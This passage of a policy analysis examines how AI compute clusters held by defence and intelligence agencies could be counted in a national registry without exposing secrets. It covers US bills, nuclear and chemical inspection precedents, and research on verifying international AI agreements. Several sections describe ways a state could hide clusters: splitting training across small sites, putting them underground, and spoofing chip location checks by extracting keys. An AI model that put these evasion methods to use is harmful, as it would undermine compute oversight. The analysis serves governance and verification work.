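A centre of at least 25 MW that is "co-located or otherwise shares commercial space with" a dedicated federal centre has to report like any other. Warner evidently wanted to stop companies from avoiding reporting on a commercial hall by placing it next to a secret one. The clause does that well as long as the commercial hall has no federal customers. If it has even one, the hall becomes dual-use and its operator waits for the budget office's standards.

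#### The budget office's list

The director would have 180 days to write standards for federal officials to follow when compiling information on every dedicated federal centre and every dual-use centre that the government uses. The 25 MW threshold does not apply to this list, so the list would include small machine rooms. The officials would send the results to the congressional committees that oversee them.

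On paper, this gives Congress an account of defence compute. Warner tells the director to ask federal officials for the same kind of information as private operators give, as far as practicable, and to "include exemptions from disclosure to protect national security". The wording does not limit those exemptions to publication, so the director could let an intelligence agency leave a cluster out of its report to its own oversight committee. He would not have to tell Congress how many clusters he had exempted. Each committee would see reports only from the agencies it oversees, and nobody is assigned to combine the reports.

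The director must coordinate the standards with eight named bodies, including the CIA, the Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The EPA, which would receive many of the civilian reports, is not among them.

#### What the operators would report

Operators would report on energy, water, backup power and local rules on how far a building must stand from its neighbours. They would not report chips, operations per second or customers. The closest they come to compute is the monthly electricity use, the peak demand and the power usage effectiveness, which is the energy use of the whole site divided by that of its computers. If the operator of the invented base centre reported a peak of 70 MW and a ratio of 1.25, its computers would draw roughly:

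70 MW ÷ 1.25 = 56 MW

That could mean 50,000 H100s or a much larger number of ordinary servers. The Energy Department and the EPA would publish the reports every year.

A state could choose to receive the reports and would then pass them on. Fines would run to $50,000 a day for a negligent failure to report and $100,000 a day for a knowing one. King & Spalding point out that the bill does not name a federal regulator to collect them where a state has not taken on the job. The bill also sets no penalty for a federal agency that fails to compile its list.

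#### Results for the four clusters

Under Warner's bill, the agency site would report nothing to the registry. It would appear only on the budget office's list, and only if the director did not exempt it. The centre on the base would report in full, because land ownership does not affect reporting under the bill. If the Army took a few racks as part of the rent, the centre would become dual-use and would no longer report in full. The shared cluster is dual-use from the start.

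How the classified region is treated depends on how the 2007 definition of a data centre is read. If the region is a data centre in its own right and dedicated to the government, it is excluded, and the company's other halls on the campus are co-located and report in full. If the whole campus is one data centre, it is dual-use and the budget office decides what the company reports. If the other halls draw 190 MW, that purely commercial capacity would appear in the public record under the first reading but might not under the second.

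The tax part of Warner's bill shows how hard it is to write a law that depends on a share of use. It would deny a fast tax write-off to any "AI data center" without a green-building certificate, defining the term as a building at least 20% of which serves AI. King & Spalding note that the bill does not explain how to calculate the 20%, which could refer to floor space, chips, electricity or hours. A law that split clusters by defence share would have the same problem.

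The same package includes S. 5061, which would set up a public registry of advanced models. Providers would register a model before introducing it into commerce and give the National Security Agency access at least 21 days beforehand. A defence agency that trained a model only for its own use would presumably not be introducing it into commerce, so the agency would not need an exemption to keep the model off this registry.

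### The 50 MW environmental bill

Representative Don Beyer introduced H.R. 9183 in June 2026, and Senator Ed Markey introduced a Senate companion the next day. The bill would require operators of AI data centres above 50 MW to report their environmental impact to the EPA every year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). A 2024 version had left reporting voluntary.

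The text does not exempt federal sites. The Senate companion, the *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026*, places the duty on any "entity that operates" such a centre and makes no exception for defence or national security. The only information the EPA could clearly withhold from publication is confidential commercial information.

The bill probably does not cover the armed forces. It never mentions federal agencies, so it would probably fail the Justice Department's clear-statement test for fining federal agencies. The EPA could ask the Army for a report, but it would have trouble penalising a refusal. Contractors are in a worse position, because a company that runs a 60 MW cluster for an intelligence agency is an entity that operates a data centre. It would owe a report that the EPA must publish "to the maximum extent practicable". The company could not lawfully hand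 over classified details for publication, and the bill gives it no other way to comply.

H.R. 9183 also groups machines by site, whereas the 2024 Commerce draft grouped them by the links between them. Facilities on one site, or on "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites", count together. The hypothetical classified region, at 21 MW, would be counted in its campus's 211 MW total. That protects the region fairly well, because the company would report on the campus as a whole and readers would see one total. The agency site, at 28 MW, would fall below the reporting threshold, but the base centre and the shared cluster would have to be reported.

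Senator Josh Hawley's *GRID Act* (2026), another U.S. Senate proposal on data centres, uses a simple private-sector test. It covers "a private company, or other private entity" that owns, operates or maintains a data centre of 20 MW or more. This test would cover all four invented clusters, since a company owns or runs each one. At that size, it would exclude only sites that the federal government owned and ran entirely with its own staff.

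None of these bills is likely to pass before the current Congress ends, so their sponsors would have to introduce them again in 2027. They may be better received then, because Democrats, who sponsored S. 5054 and H.R. 9183, won both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), and Beyer co-chairs a new House caucus on AI safety.

### Test reactors under the Energy Department

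Nuclear power is a recent example of what can happen when a government label brings lighter rules. Michigan Public (2026) reported that until recently the Energy Department typically applied its own reactor rules, instead of NRC licensing, to only a handful of reactors on government property. Private companies that wanted to test a new design had a reason to prefer the department's authority if they could come under it.

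President Trump opened that route on 23 May 2025 with Executive Order 14301, *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy* (2025). The law distinguishes research reactors from those that demonstrate "the suitability for commercial application" of a design. Trump found that advanced reactors built under the department's auspices for purposes other than selling electricity are for research. He concluded that they fall within the jurisdiction of the Department of Energy (DOE) wherever it "exercises sufficient control", for example through a contract. He then told the energy secretary to approve at least three reactors outside the national laboratories, aiming to start a self-sustaining chain reaction in each by 4 July 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Streamlines Nuclear Reactor Testing* (2025) describes this approach as "maximizing DOE's jurisdiction".

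Most of the five tests would make these reactors civilian. The Vanguard USA's *Last Energy's Texas pilot reactor clears DOE safety analysis* (2026) describes the pilot reactor of Last Energy, a start-up that pays for its design, construction, operation and eventual dismantling. The reactor stands on a Texas university's research campus and has the same full-scale core as the commercial model, which the company hopes to place near AI data centres. Only the reactor's purpose puts it on the government side, and the president settled the question of purpose in advance for a whole class of reactors.

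The Department of Energy's own programme page describes a pathway "to fast-track commercial licensing", which is hard to reconcile with the legal theory. A defender could reply that developing a product is still research until somebody sells it, and that the companies need an NRC licence before they sell any power. That argument is reasonable, but it would apply equally well to a company that trained a commercial AI model on a government "research" cluster and released it later.

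#### The rewritten directives

The department's safety rules for these reactors consist of regulations, which it can change only after public comment, and internal directives called orders, which it can change on its own. In January 2026, NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026) revealed that the department had rewritten the orders for the pilot programme without publishing the new versions. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives* (2026), officials had cut hundreds of pages of detailed requirements and left much to the companies' discretion. Edwin Lyman, the group's director of nuclear power safety, said that the president had created the programme to "circumvent" the NRC's stricter licensing, and called the programme's legal basis dubious.

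Kathryn Huff, who ran the department's nuclear office under President Biden, told NPR (2026) that she could think of several reasons for making such rules in secret, none of them great. She expected the staff to look out for safety but thought they still needed rules to enforce it. The office was also short-staffed. It had asked universities for volunteers to help speed up its safety reviews, according to NPR (2025), while the NRC was only consulting on the programme.

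The department replied that it was committed to "the highest standards of safety", including for reactors on its own authorisation route. In February it told NPR (2026), which had filed a freedom of information request, that it had put the directives online "to ensure broad public access". A spokesperson said it had posted them earlier that year. Publication addressed the complaint about secrecy from then on, but the department did not explain in its reply why it had applied the rules to private companies for months before outsiders could read them.

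#### What the programme produced

The programme moved quickly. Three test reactors had started a chain reaction just before the deadline, according to Breakthrough Journal's *From Paper to Real-Life Reactors*, which defends the programme, and a fourth followed in early July. Many were small and ran at zero or low power. The journal argues that they let companies build and test hardware before a first commercial plant, a stage that earlier nuclear projects had often skipped. The president had created the programme for reactors outside the national laboratory system, but only one of the four, Valar Atomics' reactor in Utah, was outside it.

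The results then began to reach the civilian regulator. Patel's *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data* (2026) reports that on 22 October the NRC finalised a rule that lets applicants for commercial licences reuse test data and analyses from Energy Department and military demonstrations. A month later, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026), it issued guidance to speed up reviews of designs that the Energy Department or the military had already authorised. So the NRC keeps its authority over commercial plants, but another agency will have done part of the review under its own rules before the NRC sees a design.

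The example is limited, because the Energy Department did not use a defence label for the pilot reactors and the president set out what he was doing in a published order. But the programme does show how far a test of "control" or purpose can stretch when the people applying it want more activity on their side of the line.

### A defence label for AI data centres

The president signed a second order the same day, Executive Order 14299, *Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (Federal Register, 2025). It tells the energy secretary to begin designating AI data centres as "critical defense facilities" where appropriate. The designation can cover all or part of a centre "located at or operated in coordination with" Energy Department sites.

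The label is meant to protect the power supply of important sites, and it does not exempt anyone from reporting. But if Congress later exempted "defence facilities" from a registry without writing a new definition, a company with no defence customers could claim the exemption by building a commercial data centre on one of the 16 sites the department has identified. Perhaps it could also do so by working with the department from its own land.

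The order gives companies other reasons to come under the department's authority. The secretary is to use every available legal means to authorise privately funded reactors that power AI infrastructure on department sites. He must also set aside at least 20 tonnes of enriched uranium for private projects that the department regulates on those sites.

### Private data centres on army bases

The US Army wants private companies to invest in data centres on its bases, so the invented base centre is a realistic case. Bloomberg Law's *US Army Warns Lawmakers Draft Legislation Risks Data Center Push* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a senior Army official, speaking anonymously, objected to two congressional proposals to limit Chinese-sourced equipment in defence-related data centres. The official said that American industry does not yet make some of the necessary components, so the limits would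 make the centres hard to build and discourage private investors while demand for computing was soaring.

The objection, as reported, was about supply and money, with no mention of secrecy. The lawmakers behind the proposals evidently consider the centres close enough to defence to need special equipment rules, while the Army worries about keeping its commercial partners. If the Army also leased space to companies with civilian customers, a registry law that excluded everything on military land would exempt those companies too, which Congress might not have intended.

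Power supply on bases could later make such centres harder to check from outside. Executive Order 14299 requires the Army to have a reactor running at a domestic base by 30 September 2028, under its own regulation. An Army programme called Janus has already looked at a site at Fort Benning for three 1 MW reactors made by Radiant, a start-up. Electricity that a reactor supplies directly on the base would not appear in a utility's sales records, which auditors might otherwise use to find an unlisted cluster. For now the amounts are small:

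3,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 2,100 chips

That is a fraction of any threshold in the bills before Congress. A 70 MW centre would still need a grid connection or a far larger plant, and its operator would have the figures. Filing them with a registry body would cost a private company much less than replacing its Chinese components, so the Army would need an argument other than cost to keep commercial centres on its land out of the registry.

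## Whether defence clusters can be counted without exposing secrets

Even when an agency cannot object to a registry's cost, it can object that an entry would reveal secrets. The strength of that objection depends on what the entry contains, who keeps it and who may read it. A foreign intelligence service would learn a great deal from a full record of every defence cluster, but very little from one national total published once a year.

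### What an entry could reveal

If a registry listed an intelligence agency's site with 20,000 H100s drawing 28 MW, an adversary could use its location to decide where to point satellites, which staff to approach and, in a war, what to hit. The power supply is almost as sensitive, because an attacker could stop a cluster that depends on one substation by disabling the substation. A hall of chips designed to run finished models would suggest that an agency uses models somebody else trained, while thousands of training chips joined by fast links would suggest that it trains its own. Successive entries would also show when the cluster grew, and an adversary could compare those dates with events.

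A reader could sometimes infer an agency's mission even though no field in the registry would state it. Suppose the registry shows that a cluster in a certain county doubled in size in June. The local utility had applied the previous autumn to build a second power line, and a nearby contractor has been advertising for speakers of one foreign language. None of these facts is secret, but together they suggest that an agency is preparing to process intercepted speech in that language, and roughly when it started.

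In the United States, Executive Order 13526 of 2009 lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified facts if the combination reveals a connection that the separate facts do not. The appeal court in the Groom Lake case accepted similar reasoning.

The argument that a harmless fact could reveal a secret when combined with others has no obvious limit, since it could apply to almost any fact. An outsider cannot judge the claim without seeing the other facts, so an agency could use it to withhold its chip count altogether. A registry law could reasonably require the agency to show a cleared reviewer which other facts an adversary would combine with the entry and what the adversary would then learn.

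Even a bare total can leak. Suppose the government published the defence total every quarter, and it rose from 110,000 chips to 130,000 just as a new substation began to feed one classified campus. Most readers would put the extra 20,000 chips there. An annual figure would blend the changes at several sites, and rounding to the nearest 50,000 would hide more, but rounding also damages the national count. In the earlier example, 970,000 chips remained in the country, civilian operators reported 830,000 and the exact defence figure left 30,000 unexplained. With the defence total rounded to 100,000:

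970,000 − 830,000 − 100,000 = 40,000 unexplained

The officials who work out the balance therefore need the exact number, even if the public gets a rounded one.

### What outsiders can already see

Large sites are hard to hide, and their operators usually have to apply publicly for a grid connection. Checks on large AI data centres are probably straightforward because intelligence agencies are likely to know where the centres are, according to the notes to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that would gather most AI chips into monitored sites.

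Small sites are different. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put the power needs of 5,000 H100s at about 6 MW, roughly what 5,500 American homes use. They cite an estimate of some 500 data centres worldwide with a capacity above 10 MW, so a 6 MW site would not stand out. They think that searching for secret data centres might work above 50,000 chips, and that a government could probably hide a cluster of 5,000. Hiding also gets easier with time, because computing per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year. A cluster that matched today's 28 MW site three years from now would need only:

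28 MW ÷ 1.6³ ≈ 6.8 MW

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), power readings and infrared images can reveal a large computing site but cannot by themselves distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling. Ansari found no published study of how often such methods raise false alarms.

A registry entry would therefore mainly reveal the customer's name and the existence of smaller sites, so the choice of reporting threshold affects secrecy as well as administration. The Commerce Department's 2024 threshold, at about 100,000 H100s or 140 MW, would have listed hardly any site that a foreign government could not already see. Europe's threshold of 500 kW, or about 360 chips, would list many that satellites could not identify. A registry could count every defence cluster in the total but require individual entries only for large ones, which would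 protect the small sites but make the registry harder to check.

### Whether a civilian body could keep the file

#### The theft of 2015

The best-known failure of civilian custody happened at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's personnel office, which held background-check records on federal employees and contractors. OPM discovered in late May 2015 that these records had been stolen, and in July it announced that the theft included the Social Security numbers and other sensitive information of 21.5 million people. Of these, 19.7 million had applied for a background check and 1.8 million were others, mostly applicants' spouses or partners, according to OPM's breakdown as reproduced by the Center for Homeland Defense and Security (CHDS). The records covered where people had lived, studied and worked, as well as their relatives and acquaintances (Information Security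 Oversight Office [ISOO], 2015).

In that announcement, OPM estimated that about 1.1 million people had had their fingerprints stolen. Eleven weeks later OPM (2015) raised the figure to about 5.6 million, because its staff and the Defense Department had found archived records that nobody had analysed. Government experts thought that thieves could do little with fingerprints at the time, but warned that this might change. A cluster's address is like a fingerprint in that its owner cannot easily replace it after a leak.

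The OPM theft is a strong argument against putting defence entries in an ordinary online registry, but a weaker one against civilian custody. OPM held records on millions of people, and many officials needed to use them. A file on 50 defence clusters would fit on a few dozen pages, so the registry body could keep it in a safe or on a computer with no network connection. Intelligence agencies lose files too. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, copied a large number of its documents. But one dishonest clerk could take all of a short file at once.

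#### Civilian offices with cleared staff

ISOO is a useful precedent. It is part of the National Archives, a civilian agency, and its cleared staff oversee how the whole executive branch, including the armed forces and intelligence agencies, classifies and protects information. Executive Order 13526 lets it require reports and review agencies' programmes on site. An agency head can refuse access to a category of information if they think access would be exceptionally dangerous, but must justify the refusal in writing to the president. ISOO has no access until the president replies.

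A registry body could work under the same rule. It would not win every dispute, but an agency's field office could not quietly refuse its requests, as Energy Department staff have done with the Safety Board despite the board's legal right of access. For years, ISOO's published estimate of what agencies spent on protecting secrets left out the main intelligence agencies because their costs were secret. ISOO does not appear to have suffered a theft like OPM's, although it keeps far fewer sensitive records and is a less obvious target.

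GAO's experience shows that security clearances do not guarantee auditors access. Its auditors hold clearances and examine secret Pentagon programmes, but they have had much less access to intelligence agencies. GAO stopped auditing the CIA in the early 1960s because it could not see enough to do useful work. Federal law lets it sue an agency that withholds records, unless the records concern activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. In 2011 the director of national intelligence told agencies to cooperate with GAO, but generally reserved reviews of core work such as collection and analysis for the congressional intelligence committees.

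A chip count is closer to a property inventory than to an intelligence operation, so GAO would have a reasonable case for seeing one. An agency could reply that its computing capacity reveals how much material it can process. Congress could settle the argument in advance by stating in the registry law that cleared auditors may see the number and type of chips an agency holds, whatever the chips are used for.

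### A graded entry

The registry could hold each entry at several levels of detail and give each level to a reader able to check it.

| Level | Contents | Readers | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed record | Location, owner, operator, main customer, chip types and numbers, fast links and power supply of each cluster | A few cleared officials | Cleared inspectors, through site visits and suppliers' sales records |
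| Cleared summary | Chips and clusters held by each agency, changes over the year, estimated error, refused inspections | Legislators on the relevant committees and their cleared staff | GAO or an inspector general, by adding up the sealed records |
| Public total | One rounded figure for all defence clusters, once a year | Anyone | Outside researchers, roughly, by subtracting civilian entries from trade figures |

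For the 110,000 chips in the earlier example, the sealed record might describe 50 clusters. The summary for legislators might list 40,000 chips in 12 clusters for the intelligence agencies and 70,000 chips in 38 clusters for the armed forces. The public would see "about 100,000", and a few cleared staff at the registry body would use the exact total for the national balance.

The sealed record need not leave the agency. Nuclear inspectors already work on similar terms. *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) model for inspections in countries without nuclear weapons, limits the IAEA to the minimum information it needs. If a state considers some design information especially sensitive, inspectors can study it on the state's premises, provided it stays available for them to examine again.

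An agency that keeps its own record could alter it before an inspection. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file, would expose the change. The agency would add a long random number to the record, calculate the hash and send only the hash to the registry body. Without the random number, somebody who had stolen the hash could test guesses about the contents until one matched. At the next visit, inspectors would read the record and the random number, recalculate the hash and compare it with the one the agency sent. Changing a single digit would produce a different hash. Inspectors would still have to count machines, because a matching hash proves only that nobody has edited the record since the agency sent the hash, not that the record was accurate.

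In practice, legislators are the least able to see the full count, because each committee oversees only some of the agencies, as it would under Senator Warner's bill. A graded system would need at least one cleared reader, perhaps GAO, with the right to see every sealed record and calculate the total.

Agencies would find a public total the easiest level of disclosure to accept. The United States has published a single yearly figure for its national intelligence budget since 2007, after decades of officials mostly insisting that the total had to stay secret. A chip total would reveal somewhat more, since it measures a particular capability, but it would not show where the chips were or which agency held them.

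### What foreign inspectors could see

A government can vet its own inspectors but not a rival's, so an international agreement on compute would need stricter limits on inspections. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for international AI institutions, notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control during the Cold War. The agreements of the early 1970s relied instead on satellites, aerial photographs, seismographs and espionage. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared exposing their trade secrets. The proposal would therefore restrict inspections to the largest clusters and design the visits to protect commercial information.

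But attitudes can change. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the START I nuclear arms treaty, and its parties carried out hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years.

#### Nuclear material in military use

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids countries without nuclear weapons from making them, but it does not forbid other military uses of nuclear material, such as fuelling submarines. VCDNP (2023), a non-proliferation research centre in Vienna, explains that the committee that negotiated the model inspection agreement (INFCIRC/153) therefore had to provide for such uses. It did so in paragraph 14.

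A state that wants to take nuclear material out of inspection must first inform the IAEA of the activity. It must confirm that the use does not break any promise to keep the material for peaceful purposes, and that nobody will make explosives from the material in the meantime. The two sides then agree on an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which inspections will stop. The state must keep the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the withdrawn material and of any exports. Inspections resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use. The IAEA must agree to the arrangement, but only on timing, procedure and reporting, and it does not approve the military activity or receive classified knowledge of it.

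A registry could copy this almost exactly. An agency taking over 20,000 chips from a civilian cluster would report their number and type, and the registry body would move them from the civilian total to the defence total. When the agency gave the chips up, they would return to the civilian total. Officials would never ask what the chips computed. The national total would stay accurate because they would record each transfer when it happened.

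The ban on nuclear weapons covers all of a country's material, but inspectors cannot readily verify that naval fuel has stayed out of weapons while it is exempt from inspection (Carlson, 2021). John Carlson, a former head of Australia's safeguards office, calls the situation "somewhat problematic" and thinks it could, depending on the circumstances, undermine the purpose of the treaty.

The question became practical with AUKUS, the pact under which Britain and the United States are helping Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines. In 2025 the IAEA circulated a summary of a discussion critical of the pact, though the summary does not state the agency's own view. Participants objected that Australia would receive large amounts of weapon-grade uranium outside inspection, which they said raised serious concerns about how paragraph 14 should apply.

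A domestic registry would have less trouble with this gap, because a country's own security-cleared auditors could check withdrawn chips that foreign inspectors could not. An international registry would have to rely on the state's own account of those chips, as the IAEA would for naval fuel.

#### Facilities the United States leaves out

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five countries it recognises as nuclear-weapon states to accept inspections. The United States volunteered to accept them in an agreement signed in 1977 and in force since December 1980, partly to show other countries that inspections would not put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. The International Atomic Energy Agency may apply safeguards at all American facilities except those "associated with activities with direct national security significance". The US government decides which facilities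 to exclude, and it can add sites to the eligible list or remove them.

According to the NRC, more than 250 of the facilities it licenses had been on the list by the end of 2020. The IAEA was collecting accounting data from four of them and had inspected 12, under 5%, since 1980. The small number of inspections does not by itself imply obstruction, since the IAEA chooses the sites and has little reason to send inspectors to a country that openly has nuclear weapons.

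A later protocol widened the range of places that the United States declares but kept the exclusion. According to the State Department's analysis, *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, the United States can refuse to apply the protocol wherever it would give the IAEA access to activities of direct national security significance. The UK's agreement (UK government, 2018) likewise allows exclusions, but only for national security reasons.

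American-style exclusions are much looser than paragraph 14, which at least requires a state to report the total quantity it has withdrawn. If the main AI powers insisted on such exclusions in a compute treaty, each would receive reports on the other's commercial clusters but learn nothing about the clusters that worried it most. Paragraph 14 terms would add a total for those clusters, though no outsider could verify it.

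#### Managed access at chemical sites

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, goes further than either arrangement because it lets foreign inspectors enter secret military sites. A member state that suspects another of cheating can request a "challenge inspection" of any location on the other's territory. The inspected state cannot refuse, although the executive council can stop an inspection if three-quarters of its members consider it frivolous or abusive.

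The inspected state can, however, limit what the team sees through a procedure called managed access. Its staff may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict sample analysis to checking for banned or controlled chemicals. They may ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings or rooms at random instead of entering all of them. In exceptional cases, they may let only individual inspectors into the most sensitive areas. If the state keeps something covered, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the object is unrelated to the suspected violation.

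Counting chips suits these methods well, because an inspector does not need to look at a screen or a cable. Suppose a hall has 600 racks with 32 chips in each, or 19,200 chips. The inspectors choose 25 racks at random, and staff open those and leave the rest covered. If 60 of the racks were empty, the probability that the inspectors would see only full ones is:

(540 ÷ 600) × (539 ÷ 599) × … × (516 ÷ 576) ≈ 0.07

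Inspectors would therefore expose the false count about 93% of the time while looking inside one rack in 24. This catches an agency that overstates its chip count. To catch one that understates it, inspectors would also need to check rooms chosen at random, including rooms the agency says hold no chips.

Even so, the precedent is only a legal one. No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how managed access would work against a government determined to hide something.

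### Military and hidden clusters in studies of AI agreements

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how governments could verify an AI agreement when some of them are determined to cheat. It is a RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews and has not been formally peer reviewed. The paper concentrates on activity that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months, but suggests that a threshold of hundreds of thousands might be more practical. An agency with 20,000 chips would be covered by the lower threshold but not the higher one.

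#### Owning a cluster and using it

Baker and colleagues separate declarations of ownership from declarations of use. A declaration of use would include model weights and code, which a rival could exploit directly, so they would want technology that lets inspectors check these without copying them. A declaration of ownership would list where the chips are and who controls them. They consider this less sensitive, but concede that an enemy could use it to choose military targets. They think deterrence and physical shielding would reduce that risk, and a similar risk did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from telling each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

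The comparison with nuclear arms control is useful but incomplete. Each superpower received a list of the other's nuclear forces in return for its own, whereas an agency that files with a domestic registry learns nothing about foreign clusters. Both countries could also keep some of their nuclear weapons in submarines at sea, while an AI cluster stays in one place. The argument fits a treaty between rivals better than a national registry.

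The RAND paper has little on military use specifically. It includes one hypothetical rule limiting advanced models specialised for military purposes, and inspectors might check compliance by looking for weapons data in the training material. Baker and colleagues add that small models may be enough for many narrow military tasks, so a rule on large clusters would miss those uses.

#### The search for hidden clusters

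A government that wants to cheat will choose the method least likely to expose it, so a verification system is about as good as its weakest check. If inspectors would detect 90% of violations at declared clusters but only 30% of hidden clusters, the government would build a hidden cluster and face a 30% risk of detection. Counting the declared clusters more precisely would not raise that risk.

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and inspections of suspicious buildings as supplements, because a state could put a data centre underground, under water or inside another kind of facility, or spread training over many small sites. They put more weight on tracking chips from the factory onwards and on information from staff. The published credits list 287 contributors for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. With so many staff involved, somebody might report a violation to inspectors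 or contradict a colleague in an interview.

That reasoning is weakest for defence clusters. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a violator could use a small, well-vetted group and keep it under surveillance, which is close to how an intelligence agency staffs a secret programme. Anyone who spoke to foreign inspectors would also risk prosecution unless the agreement protected them.

Scher and Thiergart assume the same kind of adversary, a state willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating, and reach a similar conclusion about buildings. An agreement might require each country to disclose every data centre above 5 MW, but the list would include sites that run classified government networks, where governments would resist inspections. Most of the inspections would also be pointless, because more than 80% of the power that data centres use goes to work other than AI.

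Distributed training, in which several sites work on one model, makes clusters harder to find. Scher and Thiergart imagine a state dividing 100,000 H100s among 20 sites of 5,000. Even if this made the training run 30% more expensive, a government set on cheating could afford it. Each site would draw only about 6 MW, below both the Commerce Department's 2024 threshold and the 25 MW threshold in Warner's bill. Makers of advanced AI chips depend on fewer than 20 fabrication plants, so inspectors who tracked chips from those plants would have far fewer places to watch.

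Scher and Thiergart also recommend keeping AI data centres out of sensitive military facilities, because verification there could be much harder. The US Army's effort to bring private data centres onto its bases runs against that advice. A civilian cluster on a military base would be subject to the base's secrecy, and a foreign government could not easily tell it from a defence cluster.

#### Proof without a visit

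Hardware could eventually replace some inspections. A chip could answer signals from servers at known places, and the delay would show how far away it could be. A signal travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, so a reply that returns in 4 milliseconds has come from a chip no more than 400 km away:

200,000 km/s × 0.004 s ÷ 2 = 400 km

An agency whose chips answered the signals could show that they were in the country without giving an address. But classified clusters are normally cut off from outside networks, and an agency would be reluctant to connect one for this purpose. The answers also couldn't be trusted if someone extracted the secret key stored in a chip, because they could then make another machine answer in its place.

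A more ambitious design puts a secure processor beside each AI chip, inside a case that reveals or prevents tampering. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a sensitive facility could use such devices to show outsiders that it was analysing its data conventionally and not training powerful models on it, without revealing the analysis. The proof would hold only if the data could not be moved to another site.

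None of this technology is ready. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could develop a simple location-reporting system in one to two years and fit it to existing chips in about another year. Ansari cites estimates that meters built into the chips themselves would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take four more years before enough machines had them. He finds that the devices a treaty would need most are the least developed.

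Until then, inspectors could do much of the counting before a site holds any secrets. Baker and colleagues describe how the IAEA checks a facility's design and visits it during construction to make sure it has no hidden rooms. Registry inspectors could likewise walk through an empty hall and count the chips as contractors install them, then leave before the agency loads its data. Afterwards they would need only records of deliveries and disposals, with an occasional managed visit to confirm the machines were still there. Clusters already running would need one full count under managed access, as would any commercial cluster that an agency took over after it opened.
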